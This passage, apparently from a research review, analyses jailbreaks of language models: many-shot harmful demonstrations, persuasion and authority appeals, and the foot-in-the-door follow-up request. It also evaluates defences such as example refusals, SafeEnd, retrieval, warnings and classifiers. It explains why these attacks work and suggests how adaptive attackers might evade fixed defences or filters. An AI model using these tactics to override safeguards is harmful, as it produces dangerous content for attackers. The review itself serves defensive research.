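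The Gemini result is also in tension with Anil and colleagues' finding that examples about discrimination alone did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception. The Bayesian account can explain that failure, since such examples fit an assistant that tolerates only discrimination, but it then has to explain why financial advice alone changed Gemini's answers about loneliness. The reason may be that most questions in the Gemini test were harmless and gave the model nothing to refuse, so only the tone and quality of its advice had to change.

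### What researchers have found inside the models

If a model infers who is speaking, that inference should be detectable in its internal activity. Anil and colleagues compared the activity at user labels and at assistant labels in 1,000 conversations, and used the average difference to find a direction in the model's internal space that separates the two roles. They then replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as the names of fruits. Over the first few exchanges, the activity at each new word moved towards the role that the word stood for. This happened even in conversations that opened with the assistant, where the model initially had the roles reversed.

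The model therefore identified the speaker from context alone, which helps explain why fake role markers can work. The experiment did not test whether the model also represented the assistant as compliant.

Research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, comes closer to that question. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that a prompt can bring out traits and social roles. They cite other work as linking both refusal and emergent misalignment to a small number of directions. But such links are correlations until someone changes the activity and sees the behaviour change. Liu and colleagues ran a causal test of this kind in their own study by steering the internal activity directly, and they report a negative result. They conclude that their experiments establish when the effect occurs but do not identify a single mechanism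 behind it.

### Fine-tuning without a change of weights

Training a model on a few harmful answers can weaken its refusals. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmful answers in a prompt have nearly the same effect while the model is using that prompt.

Chen and colleagues first placed one fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations and recorded the model's internal activity at the last token before its answer. They used instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They then reduced this activity from thousands of numbers to the two dimensions that captured most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one demonstration, the request fell among the harmful prompts, which the models refuse, and with 16 it fell among the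 harmless ones. With 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations it lay in between, closer to the harmless prompts as the number increased.

To explain this drift, Chen and colleagues compare it with gradient descent, the standard method of training. For each example, gradient descent calculates which small change in the weights would make the desired answer more probable, and then makes that change. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the effect of context on part of a network can be rewritten as a temporary change in its weights. Chen and colleagues propose that harmful demonstrations produce the same kind of change as training on them would:

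*Z*\*(*x*) ≈ *Z*(*x*) − (*η*/*N*) · Σᵢ ∇*Z*(*x*) ∇*L*ᵢ

*Z*(*x*) is the internal activity for the request *x* without the demonstrations, and *Z*\*(*x*) is the activity with them. *L*ᵢ is the negative log-likelihood of the *i*-th harmful answer, and its gradient, ∇*L*ᵢ, is the change in the weights that would increase *L*ᵢ fastest. The minus sign reverses that change, so the harmful answer becomes more probable. The term ∇*Z*(*x*) converts a change in the weights into a change in activity. *N* is the number of demonstrations, and *η* (eta) is the step size.

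This is a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance. For example, the square of 1 + *e* is roughly 1 + 2*e* when *e* is small. If *e* is 0.01, the estimate is 1.02 and the true value is 1.0201, but if *e* is 1, the estimate is 3 and the true value is 4. The formula is likewise reliable only if the demonstrations change the activity slightly. A successful attack probably changes it more than that, because it moves a request from the region where the model refuses to the region where it complies.

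The formula also fits the drift less well than it appears to. It divides the sum by *N*, so 16 similar demonstrations would move the activity no further than one would. The formula would predict a steady drift only if the step size *η* grew with the number of demonstrations, which the derivation does not require.

A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues assume the equivalence with training. Context can be rewritten as a change in weights, but training on the same harmful answers might produce a different change. A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the 16 demonstrations and compare the resulting shift in activity with the shift caused by the prompt, but they do not report such a test. They call the expansion a proof in the body of their paper, but concede in its limitations section that the approximation leaves out details of the architecture, of how models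 choose their words and of how developers align them.

The measurement itself is more secure, though it comes from two small models. A two-dimensional projection can hide movement in other dimensions. The experiment also did not include harmless demonstrations of the same length for comparison, so some of the drift could come from length alone. Models do not always answer a request that looks harmless in the projection. Qwen's activity had moved entirely to the harmless side with 16 demonstrations, but even with 32 the attack succeeded on at most 39.5% of HarmBench requests.

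### Less attention for the safety instruction

Attention is the process by which a language model decides how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. It gives every token a score, *s*, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to a safety instruction is:

Σ eˢ over the instruction / (Σ eˢ over the instruction + Σ eˢ over everything else)

Every demonstration adds tokens to the second sum in the denominator, so the instruction's share falls unless its own scores rise. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a bound. If the instruction has *L*₀ tokens and the demonstrations have *L*_F, the instruction's expected share is of the order of *L*₀/(*L*₀ + *L*_F).

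If all tokens had equal scores, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of the attention next to 900 tokens of demonstrations, and 0.14% next to 70,000 tokens, about the length of the longest prompts that Anil and colleagues used against Claude 2.0. But scores differ, and if the model gave each token of the instruction 50 times the weight of an ordinary token, the instruction would still get about 7% in the longer prompt. The bound describes how the share falls as text is added, and a model that has learned to give safety instructions high scores can start from a much higher share.

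Wang and colleagues support the bound by observing that models often overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. But in their set-up the instruction comes before the demonstrations, so it stays at the beginning however many are added. They also argue, later in the paper, that the earliest tokens gain an advantage as attention accumulates from layer to layer.

Dilution explains some findings that the other accounts do not easily cover, above all the success of long harmless prompts and even meaningless text in Kim and colleagues' experiments. It does not explain why the content of the examples should matter. Gemini responded differently to safe and harmful documents of the same length, which is hard to attribute to a shortage of attention. Dilution also does not predict Wang and colleagues' finding that demonstrations made an instruction about the model's role more effective and an instruction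 about its task less effective, since both instructions should have lost attention.

The account also applies only when the prompt contains a safety instruction. Models refuse many harmful requests without one, and if demonstrations still lead them to give harmful answers, the cause must be something other than attention being drawn away from the instruction.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

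The three accounts make different predictions in some simple experiments, if each is taken to be the whole explanation.

| Change to the experiment | Inference about the speaker | Implicit fine-tuning | Diluted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use harmless demonstrations of equal length | The attack fails | The attack fails | The attack works as well |
| Leave out the safety instruction | Demonstrations still matter | Demonstrations still matter | Demonstrations add nothing |
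| Shuffle the same demonstrations | No change | No change, to first order | Little change |
| Fine-tune a copy on the demonstrations | No particular match | Activity shifts in the same direction | No particular match |

Studies disagree about whether demonstrations must contain harmful content to overcome safety training. Liu and colleagues found that they must, but Kim and colleagues often found that harmless demonstrations were enough. A fair comparison would use the same models and make harmful requests directly, without the instruction to ignore safety rules that opened most of Kim and colleagues' prompts.

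The order of demonstrations has been studied less. Chen and colleagues found that a single safe demonstration restored refusals far more effectively when it came after the harmful request than when it came at the start of the prompt. The simple versions of both accounts fail to predict this, because neither a product of independent likelihood ratios nor a sum of gradients depends on order. But a safe demonstration placed last also ends the prompt with a refusal, which the model may just copy. Shuffling a mixture of safe and harmful demonstrations while keeping the request at the end would remove that ambiguity.

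Measuring how the model's response to each individual request changes with the number of examples would be most useful for assessing the Bayesian account. If the model stops refusing each request abruptly and only the average across requests follows a power law, the slow rise that Anil and colleagues measured does not count against the account. If each request follows its own power law, later examples must have less effect than earlier ones.

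Interventions inside a model would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could raise the attention scores of the safety instruction while leaving the demonstrations in place, and see whether the model refuses again. They could also identify the direction that represents a compliant assistant and hold the activity along it constant as they add demonstrations. If the attack then stopped working, that would show that it depends on the model's inference about the speaker. These experiments require access to the weights, which makes broad changes of character hard to study. Liu and colleagues found such changes most clearly in Gemini and Grok, whose weights are not available to outsiders, and found no consistent effect in the open models they tried.

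## Can instructions, safe examples or filters protect a model in use?

A company running a model can try to block these attacks without retraining it, either by adding its own text to every prompt or by using separate software to check prompts and answers. Putting examples of refusal at the start of a prompt has worked unevenly against harmful examples. Placing a refusal or a warning after the harmful examples worked much better in the two studies that tried it, but neither study tested an attacker who had adapted to the protection.

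### Examples of refusal

Wei and colleagues proposed the In-Context Defense along with their few-shot attack. The developer places one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. They argue that an aligned model already favours refusing, so a defender should need fewer examples than an attacker.

The first tests of the defence used attacks that contain no demonstrations. One attack adds a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised on other models. Two example refusals cut its success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to zero on Llama 2, but only from 35% to 21% on Qwen. In the other attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The defence cut this attack's success rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 and from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. When the attacker could use the model's weights to optimise a string against the defended model,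 the attack still succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 65% without the defence.

Harmful demonstrations were also hard to counter. The table shows how often they worked on Vicuna when they came after the developer's refusals.

| Harmful demonstrations | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

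The second refusal added little to the first, and the attacker could offset both by adding more demonstrations. Anil and colleagues found an even smaller benefit against a longer attack. With 205 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, refusals at the start reduced the attack's success rate on requests about deception from 61% to 54%.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the defence is harmless because in their tests it added at most 2% to computing time and barely changed scores on two general benchmarks. But neither benchmark was designed to measure over-refusal, the most likely side effect of showing a model examples of refusal.

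### Adding examples to a safety instruction

Developers often put a safety instruction in the system message, and Wang and colleagues tested whether examples strengthen or weaken it. One instruction described the model's role as a safe and harmless assistant, and the other described its task as giving safe and accurate answers. Both also told the model to refuse harmful requests, so they differed less than the labels "role" and "task" suggest.

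Wang and colleagues tested each instruction alone, with three ordinary questions and answers, or with three refusals. They used small open models from Huawei, Alibaba and Meta, and took requests from the AdvBench, HarmBench, SG-Bench and XSTest collections. They rewrote each request with six known jailbreaks, including role-play, poetry and instructions not to refuse. None of the six uses harmful examples, so the results concern jailbreaks more broadly.

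The instructions alone gave most of the protection. On AdvBench, the role instruction raised the share of safe answers by an average of 19.4 percentage points across five models, and the task instruction raised it by 15.7. Wang and colleagues' main finding is that adding examples raised the share by up to 4.5 points more with the role instruction but lowered it by up to 21.2 points with the task instruction. The table shows the change for each model, with averages calculated from the published figures.

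| Model | Role, ordinary examples | Role, refusals | Task, ordinary examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Average without the reasoning model | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |

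Wang and colleagues report average gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for the role instruction. The second average leaves out the reasoning model, and the first matches the published results only if Llama 2 is also left out. Their averages for the task instruction include all five models. When every average includes all five models, examples barely change the effect of the role instruction and weaken the task instruction.

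The averages across all four collections are even less favourable. With the role instruction, ordinary examples lowered the share of safe answers by 0.6 percentage points and examples of refusals lowered it by 0.9. With the task instruction, the losses were 3.0 and 4.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 3.1 to 7.6 points, so examples could easily raise the share for an individual model. On HarmBench, for example, adding examples to the task instruction raised Qwen3's share of safe answers from 84.8% to 93.2%, although Wang and colleagues describe the losses there as consistent.

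These data therefore show a difference between the instructions, but each was tested in only one wording. A developer would have to test the exact combination of model, instruction and examples before relying on it.

Qwen3 gave fewer safe answers when it reasoned before answering. The six jailbreaks reduced its share of safe answers on AdvBench from 97.3% to 52.0% with reasoning, and from 99.0% to 75.6% without. The role instruction raised the share with reasoning to 90.8%, but adding three example refusals lowered it to 77.6%. With the task instruction, adding refusals lowered the share from 77.4% to 61.5%.

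Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives the attack another chance to persuade the model. But they did not examine the reasoning itself, and they report the effect of examples for only this reasoning model. In arithmetic tests by Zaremba and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 models became more resistant as they reasoned for longer, so the weakness may be specific to small models or to how developers trained them.

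### Examples chosen for the attack

A fixed set of refusals may not help against a jailbreak it does not resemble. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested this with Skeleton Key, a jailbreak Microsoft described in 2024. Fixed refusals reduced its average success rate on three small models from 53.4% to about 41%, but on Qwen2.5 they raised it from 42.9% to 48.0%.

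Their alternative starts with a store of 50,000 harmful requests and refusals. When developers discover a new jailbreak, they add examples of it, each with a refusal. For every incoming prompt, a second model finds the most similar stored requests, and the system inserts up to four of them with their refusals. With 100 examples of Skeleton Key in the store, that attack's average success rate fell to 20.4%. For attacks that put 50 harmful demonstrations in the prompt, the average success rate fell from 45.4% to 7.4%, compared with 20.3% for fixed refusals.

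This method also combines a task instruction with refusals, a pairing that Wang and colleagues advise against. The two results are compatible, because the retrieval experiments compared the combination with an undefended model. Even if the refusals weakened the instruction somewhat, the combination could still have made the model safer.

The method needs much more memory and time than a fixed example. Memory use nearly doubled, from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, because the retrieval model has to run as well. A general-knowledge test took 81.4 seconds instead of 48.9. Developers also can't add examples of a jailbreak until they discover it, so the first people to use a new attack would face only the general store of examples.

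### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues derived a defence called SafeEnd from their comparison between harmful demonstrations and fine-tuning. SafeEnd moves the safe example to after the user's request. The example is a single exchange, the same for every model and attack, in which someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences.

The table gives the results without and with SafeEnd. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests, some of which look harmful, so a higher refusal rate on them is worse. The last row shows the largest loss on any of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and long documents.

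| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot success, HarmBench | 63.5% → 4.2% | 39.5% → 3.5% | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.2% |
| Many-shot success, AdvBench | 74.8% → 4.5% | 43.5% → 3.8% | 10.1% → 4.3% | 10.2% → 4.0% |
| Refusals, XSTest | 9.0% → 9.2% | 19.3% → 19.7% | no result | no result |
| Refusals, OKTest | 8.0% → 8.4% | 1.6% → 3.2% | no result | no result |
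| Largest loss of ability | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

These are the best results from any added text in the studies described here, and the text adds about 0.05 seconds to each request. The benefit is much smaller on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because harmful demonstrations already worked only about 10% of the time on them. Shah and colleagues tested many-shot prompts on an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qwen2.5's refusals on OKTest doubled, though from a low starting point.

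Chen and colleagues report the length of the attack inconsistently. They label the main results as using 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere give 63.5% as Llama's rate with 64 and 22.0% as Qwen's rate with 32. The undefended rates in the table may therefore come from longer prompts than labelled. In a separate test with 32 to 256 demonstrations, SafeEnd kept the attack's success rate at or below 4.2% on four models.

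SafeEnd's results against other attacks look almost too good. Chen and colleagues also tried two attacks that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Without a defence, one succeeded on every AdvBench request to GPT-4o. With SafeEnd, both had a success rate of 0.0% on all four models and both collections.

One possible reason is that the added exchange puts a second request between the attacker's request and the model's answer. A model that answered the wrong request would score as safe. This cannot happen every time, because the models still answered ordinary test questions almost as well as before. But an automated classifier scored the attacks, so people would need to read a sample of the answers to find out what the models did.

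### Can later text change how a model represents the request?

Chen and colleagues explain SafeEnd as a correction to the model's internal activity. On their account, harmful demonstrations shift the activity for a request *x* towards the region where the model complies, and the added refusal shifts it back:

Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ Δ*Z*_harm(*x*) + Δ*Z*_safe(*x*)

This cannot be right for the request's own tokens. In these models, the activity at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, a rule called causal masking that Wang and colleagues use in one of their proofs. The refusal comes after the request, so it does not change the activity at the request's tokens, and Δ*Z*_safe(*x*) is zero there.

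The refusal can change the activity at later positions, including the last one, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The formula might hold approximately for that position. But Chen and colleagues used prompts without the added refusal when they measured the shift that harmful demonstrations cause at the end of the prompt, and they do not report repeating the measurement with the refusal.

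Their own test of placement also counts against the explanation. On Llama 3.1 and HarmBench, the many-shot attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations and 4.2% with it at the end. The refusal had only a weak effect in the first two positions, where it comes before the request and can change how the model represents that request.

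A simpler explanation is that the model repeats the refusal because it is the most recent reply. The model still answers nearly all harmless requests, so it must also detect that the attacker's request is harmful, and the recent refusal may then be enough to make it decline. Replacing the refusal with a harmless exchange of the same length, or with a refusal of a harmless request, would help to test this.

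The reason SafeEnd works affects which attacks are likely to defeat it. If it works mainly because the refusal is recent, an attacker could write a prompt that prepares the model to disregard the final exchange, which is easier because the exchange is fixed and published. Chen and colleagues call for tests against adaptive attackers but did not run any. In tests by Wei and colleagues, refusals at the start of the prompt protected models much less once attackers could optimise against them.

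### Warnings around the prompt

Anil and colleagues cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 61% to 2% by putting a plain-language warning against being jailbroken before and after the incoming prompt. This is Anthropic's best-known figure for a protection against such attacks, and their paper confirms it for requests about deception after 205 harmful demonstrations. They report a similar trend for shorter attacks.

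The paper describes only the warnings, but in the company's public summary Anil and colleagues attribute the result to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". The difference matters because a warning added to every prompt could make the model more reluctant to answer legitimate requests, while most users would never receive the warning if a classifier first picked out suspicious prompts. The paper leaves the effect on the model's usefulness to future work.

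The experiment also did not test the warning at the start separately from the one at the end. SafeEnd's results suggest that the one at the end may have produced most of the effect. A provider has an advantage there because it can always place text after everything the user writes. But position is probably not the only factor, since the retrieval method of Chen and colleagues puts all its text before the user's prompt and still had a large effect against 50 demonstrations.

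Providers could also limit the length of prompts. Anthropic describes this as the simplest way to prevent many-shot attacks entirely, but rejects it because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A limit would also not stop few-shot attacks, which worked on Llama 2 despite its short context window.

### Filters and classifiers

A filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does. Because it is a separate program, it can work even when an attack has completely overcome the model's own refusals.

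One of the simplest filters measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, under a language model. If the average negative log-likelihood per token is 2, the perplexity is about 7.4 (*e* squared). A filter can reject the random-looking strings produced by some automated attacks because their perplexity is high. Harmful demonstrations are usually written in ordinary language, so, as Wei and colleagues point out, such a filter cannot easily detect them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks by only 4 to 8 points. It also added about 0.9 seconds to each prompt with 64 demonstrations, because a model had to process the whole text again.

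Trained classifiers look for harmful meaning instead of improbable wording. Llama Guard, a language model from Meta, can label both prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues did not test it as a defence, but they checked that its third version labelled the question and the answer in every demonstration as unsafe. They also counted an attack as successful when that version labelled the attacked model's answer as unsafe.

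A filter that applied Llama Guard 3 to each exchange separately would therefore have flagged all the demonstrations in that experiment. As an output filter, it would have blocked every answer counted as a success. These results would be weak evidence of how well it stops real attacks, because the experiment selected demonstrations that the classifier recognises as harmful and could not count harmful answers that it misses. An attacker could search for demonstrations that the classifier accepts.

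Filters harm legitimate users mainly through false alarms, which are more likely in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000 and its errors are independent. If the provider blocks a conversation after a single flag, a harmless conversation of 200 exchanges has an 18% chance of being blocked. Requiring ten flags would almost eliminate that risk and still catch most many-shot attacks, but it would miss few-shot attacks with five demonstrations.

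Even a low rate of false alarms can affect more honest users than attackers. Suppose 100 of a million prompts are attacks, and a classifier detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would block 95 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate prompts. To make false alarms less disruptive, a provider could send flagged prompts for a second check or add a warning to them instead of blocking them.

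Input and output filters also make different mistakes. An input filter would flag a moderator's request to summarize abusive conversations pasted into the prompt, although the answer may be harmless. An output filter would avoid that error, but it has to hold back the answer until the check finishes or interrupt it partway through.

Input and output filters also differ in how much computing they need, because an input filter has to read the whole many-shot prompt, whereas an output filter can read the answer alone. None of these studies reports how often a trained classifier detects many-shot attacks, how often it flags legitimate prompts or how much computing it needs, so they cannot show whether a classifier would protect a model better than a sentence of warning at the end of the prompt.

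## Does invoking an authority make a model more likely to comply?

An attacker who invokes an authority needs no harmful demonstrations, so the prompt contains little that a filter could recognise apart from the request itself. The largest experiments on this method come from the Generative AI Labs at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In the newer of its two studies, models complied 35% of the time when a famous scientist made the request and 25% of the time when a stranger did. They complied even more often when the request had no story around it.

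### An early result on an older model

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro et al., 2025) tested seven principles that psychologists use to explain why people agree to requests: authority, commitment (acting consistently with what one has already done), liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (doing what others do) and unity (a shared identity). Robert Cialdini, the psychologist best known for these principles, was one of the researchers.

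They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated medicine. For each combination of request and principle, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control that matched it in length, tone and context but omitted or neutralised the principle. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, which gave 28,000 conversations.

The model complied in 72.0% of conversations that used a persuasion principle and in 33.3% of the controls. Authority had a larger effect than most of the principles, raising compliance from 31.9% to 72.4% for the insult request and from 4.7% to 95.2% for the medicine request. In the authority prompt, the user said that a well-known AI developer had assured them the model would help. In the control, the user attributed the same assurance to someone who knew nothing about AI. The users cited another person's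 endorsement and claimed no expertise of their own.

Two of the control prompts produced very different results, though neither was meant to persuade. GPT-4o mini explained how to make the medicine 0.7% of the time in the control for commitment, which contained only the request, and 99.9% of the time in the control for liking, which opened with a few friendly sentences about something else. For this model, incidental wording could matter as much as any principle of persuasion.

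In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the researchers tried 49 combinations of principle and request. The model always complied with the control prompt in 12 combinations and never complied with either prompt in ten. In the remaining 27, the principles raised compliance from 23% to 33%, a much smaller gain than GPT-4o mini's. Meincke and colleagues now call the 2025 study preliminary.

### The 2026 study

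In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, and the researchers kept reasoning on. These were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

Every request asked for help making a regulated substance. The researchers started from official US lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, grouped the substances by type and tried each one in a pilot. They then drew one substance from each of six groups, excluding any that the models always refused or always helped with, because with those they could not tell whether one prompt was more persuasive than another.

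The researchers ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts, 126,000 in all. Because newer models often give part of an answer, a judge model scored each reply as no compliance if it was a refusal, partial compliance if it named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures, and full compliance if it included such details.

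Two people also rated some of the replies independently, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.73 (ρ, or rho), where 0 means the ratings are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation would stay high even if the judge were consistently too lenient, so it supports the comparison between prompts better than it supports the exact rates. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the human check covered 70 conversations and that the headline rates count compliance "in some capacity". The rates therefore include partial answers and are not the share of conversations that produced usable instructions.

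The table shows the published rates, with the differences calculated from them.

| Principle | Control | With the principle | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | +36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | +7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | +7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | +19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | +22 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | +16.0 |

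Each principle raised compliance in each of the three models, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, an article in the business school's magazine, slightly overstates the effect when it says that persuasion "more than double[d] the odds" of compliance. The odds, which are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, rose from 0.55 to 1.05, a factor of about 1.9. The compliance rate rose by a factor of less than 1.5.

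### Authority compared with a stranger, and with nobody

In the 2026 authority prompts, the model plays a student in a short scene with a famous scientist and a stranger. Both characters appear in both versions, and only the asker changes. This control is well designed because it rules out the scientist's name alone causing the effect, for example by making the prompt sound more academic. The control for unity also has a stranger asking, but without the scientist in the scene, and its rate was almost the same as the authority control's (23% against 25%).

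The control does not show whether the scientist raised compliance or the stranger lowered it. A stranger who walks up and asks how to make a controlled drug seems suspicious, so a model might refuse that character more readily than a user who just asks. The control for commitment can help check this, because its published example contains only the request. The researchers used the same models and substances for every principle, so the rates are comparable, although they did not design the study for this comparison. The table shows these rates alongside the 2025 results.

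| | Request alone | Authority control | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, insult | 18.8% | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| 2025, medicine | 0.7% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| 2026, six substances | 47% | 25% | 35% |

In 2025, an expert's endorsement made GPT-4o mini far more compliant than the request alone did, but in 2026, the scene with the scientist lowered the newer models' compliance by 12 percentage points compared with the request alone. Perhaps the fictional scene made the request for drug instructions look like a jailbreak to the models, and having a scientist ask only partly offset that.

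The drop in the effect of invoking authority between the two studies is weak evidence of how much models have improved, because the later study used different models, requests, scoring and wording. It also replaced an endorsement of the user's request with a character in a story.

Neither study tests what happens when users claim credentials of their own. In the 2025 prompts, the expert is someone the user has spoken to, and in the 2026 prompts, the expert is a historical figure who is clearly not the user. The 10-point gain therefore doesn't show how a model would respond to a user who claims to be a chemist, a doctor or a security tester. In security work, there is evidence that such claims can make models refuse more often.

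### An earlier request that the model grants

Commitment had a much larger effect than authority. In the commitment condition, the user first makes a related, easier request, the model answers, and the user then makes the real request. The earlier exchange raised compliance from 47% to 83%. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique and attribute its effect on people to a wish to act consistently.

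For a language model, the earlier exchange also works as a demonstration. When the real request arrives, the prompt already contains a similar request followed by a helpful answer, as in a few-shot attack with a single example. Here, though, the model wrote the answer itself, so the attacker doesn't need to compose harmful text or forge an assistant's reply, and the answer appears under a genuine role marker even in an ordinary chat window. A filter that searches for harmful demonstrations may find nothing, because the model did not refuse the earlier request.

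The effect is surprisingly large compared with the results for few-shot attacks. When Wei and colleagues put one harmful demonstration before a request, it barely changed the answers of three of their four models. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of requests, because the Wharton team selected ones that the models already granted some of the time. The Wharton team's earlier exchange was also closely related to the real request, whereas Wei and colleagues picked their demonstrations at random. A related answer may give the model technical material to adapt, an effect unrelated to consistency.

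The experiment cannot separate these causes because its control has no earlier exchange. A second control, with an earlier question on an unrelated subject and an answer of similar length, would show how much of the effect comes from having any cooperative exchange first. If a related question still worked much better, the remaining effect would come from the subject matter or from the model imitating its last answer.

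The commitment result adds little evidence that models respond to social pressure, because in-context learning predicts it without any appeal to social psychology. The overall gain of 16 points is an average over all seven persuasion principles, and without commitment the average falls to about 12 points.

### How much depends on the wording and the request

Unity shows most clearly that a small change in wording can matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with one of the six substances 6% of the time when a stranger in the scene asked and 66% of the time when a close relative did, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Across all models and substances, unity added only 22 percentage points. The study tested each principle with essentially one wording, so its 126,000 conversations measure the effect of those particular prompts very precisely but provide much weaker evidence about other appeals to authority.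 Meincke and colleagues warn that their results do not rank the principles.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that the team also had to make some cues less conspicuous, because newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic. The models sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. One, for example, wrote that the user was trying to flatter it. The published gains therefore come from fairly subtle prompts rather than a random sample of what users might write, and a blunt claim that an expert approves of the request could have no effect or could backfire.

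Choosing requests from a middle band also makes the effect look larger. Invoking an authority raised the odds of compliance from 0.33 (25% compliance against 75% refusal) to 0.54, a factor of 1.6. If that factor were the same for every request, the compliance rate would rise from 50% to 62% for a request that the model grants half the time, but only from 0.1% to 0.16% for one that it rarely grants. For a request that it never grants, the rate would stay at zero whatever the factor.

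Results for requests chosen in another way also fit this pattern. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play pairs of characters of unequal status, such as a school principal and a teacher. They measured how often one character complied when the other made an unsafe request, taken from a collection of requests that models should refuse.

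| Model | Lower-status character asks | Higher-status character asks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The gains are only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, but the odds rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, close to the Wharton figure for authority. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and prompts differ, and human annotators agreed with the judge model on only 80% of the answers they checked. The responding model was also playing a subordinate, and that persona could account for some of the difference. Still, both experiments suggest that a requester's status has a modest effect, which looks large in percentage points only when the model was already about as likely to comply as to refuse.

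However, a low starting rate does not always protect a model. GPT-4o mini's compliance with the medicine request rose from 4.7% to 95.2%, which multiplies the odds by about 400. An increase in odds measured on one set of requests or one wording may not hold for another.

### Deference learned from human text

Meincke and colleagues explain the effect of authority by what models read in pretraining. Human writing contains many passages in which someone with a title or credential asks for something and others agree. A model that predicts the next word from such text should learn that agreement is more likely after an expert's request than after a stranger's:

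P(agreement | request, expert) > P(agreement | request, stranger)

When a prompt mentions an expert, the model gives more probability to the opening words of a compliant answer, and those words make the rest of the answer more likely. This doesn't require the model to believe anything about the expert, because its training text includes people deferring to experts, sometimes when they should not have. In a 1966 experiment that Meincke and colleagues cite, nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a caller claimed to be a physician.

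Fine-tuning could strengthen the pattern. People who compare a model's answers tend to favour polite and cooperative ones, so training on their preferences may reward deference as well as politeness. The team described all of this as speculation in 2025 and as "the most plausible account" a year later.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The effect appeared in models from three companies that train on similar text but have their own approaches to safety, and reasoning did not remove it. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan in an interview, without giving figures, that models were more likely to do something if a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect, as one would expect if the models had learned from text in which people follow other people. Earlier, *The Dark Side of Trust* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that invented citations to authoritative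 sources could also get models to answer harmful requests.

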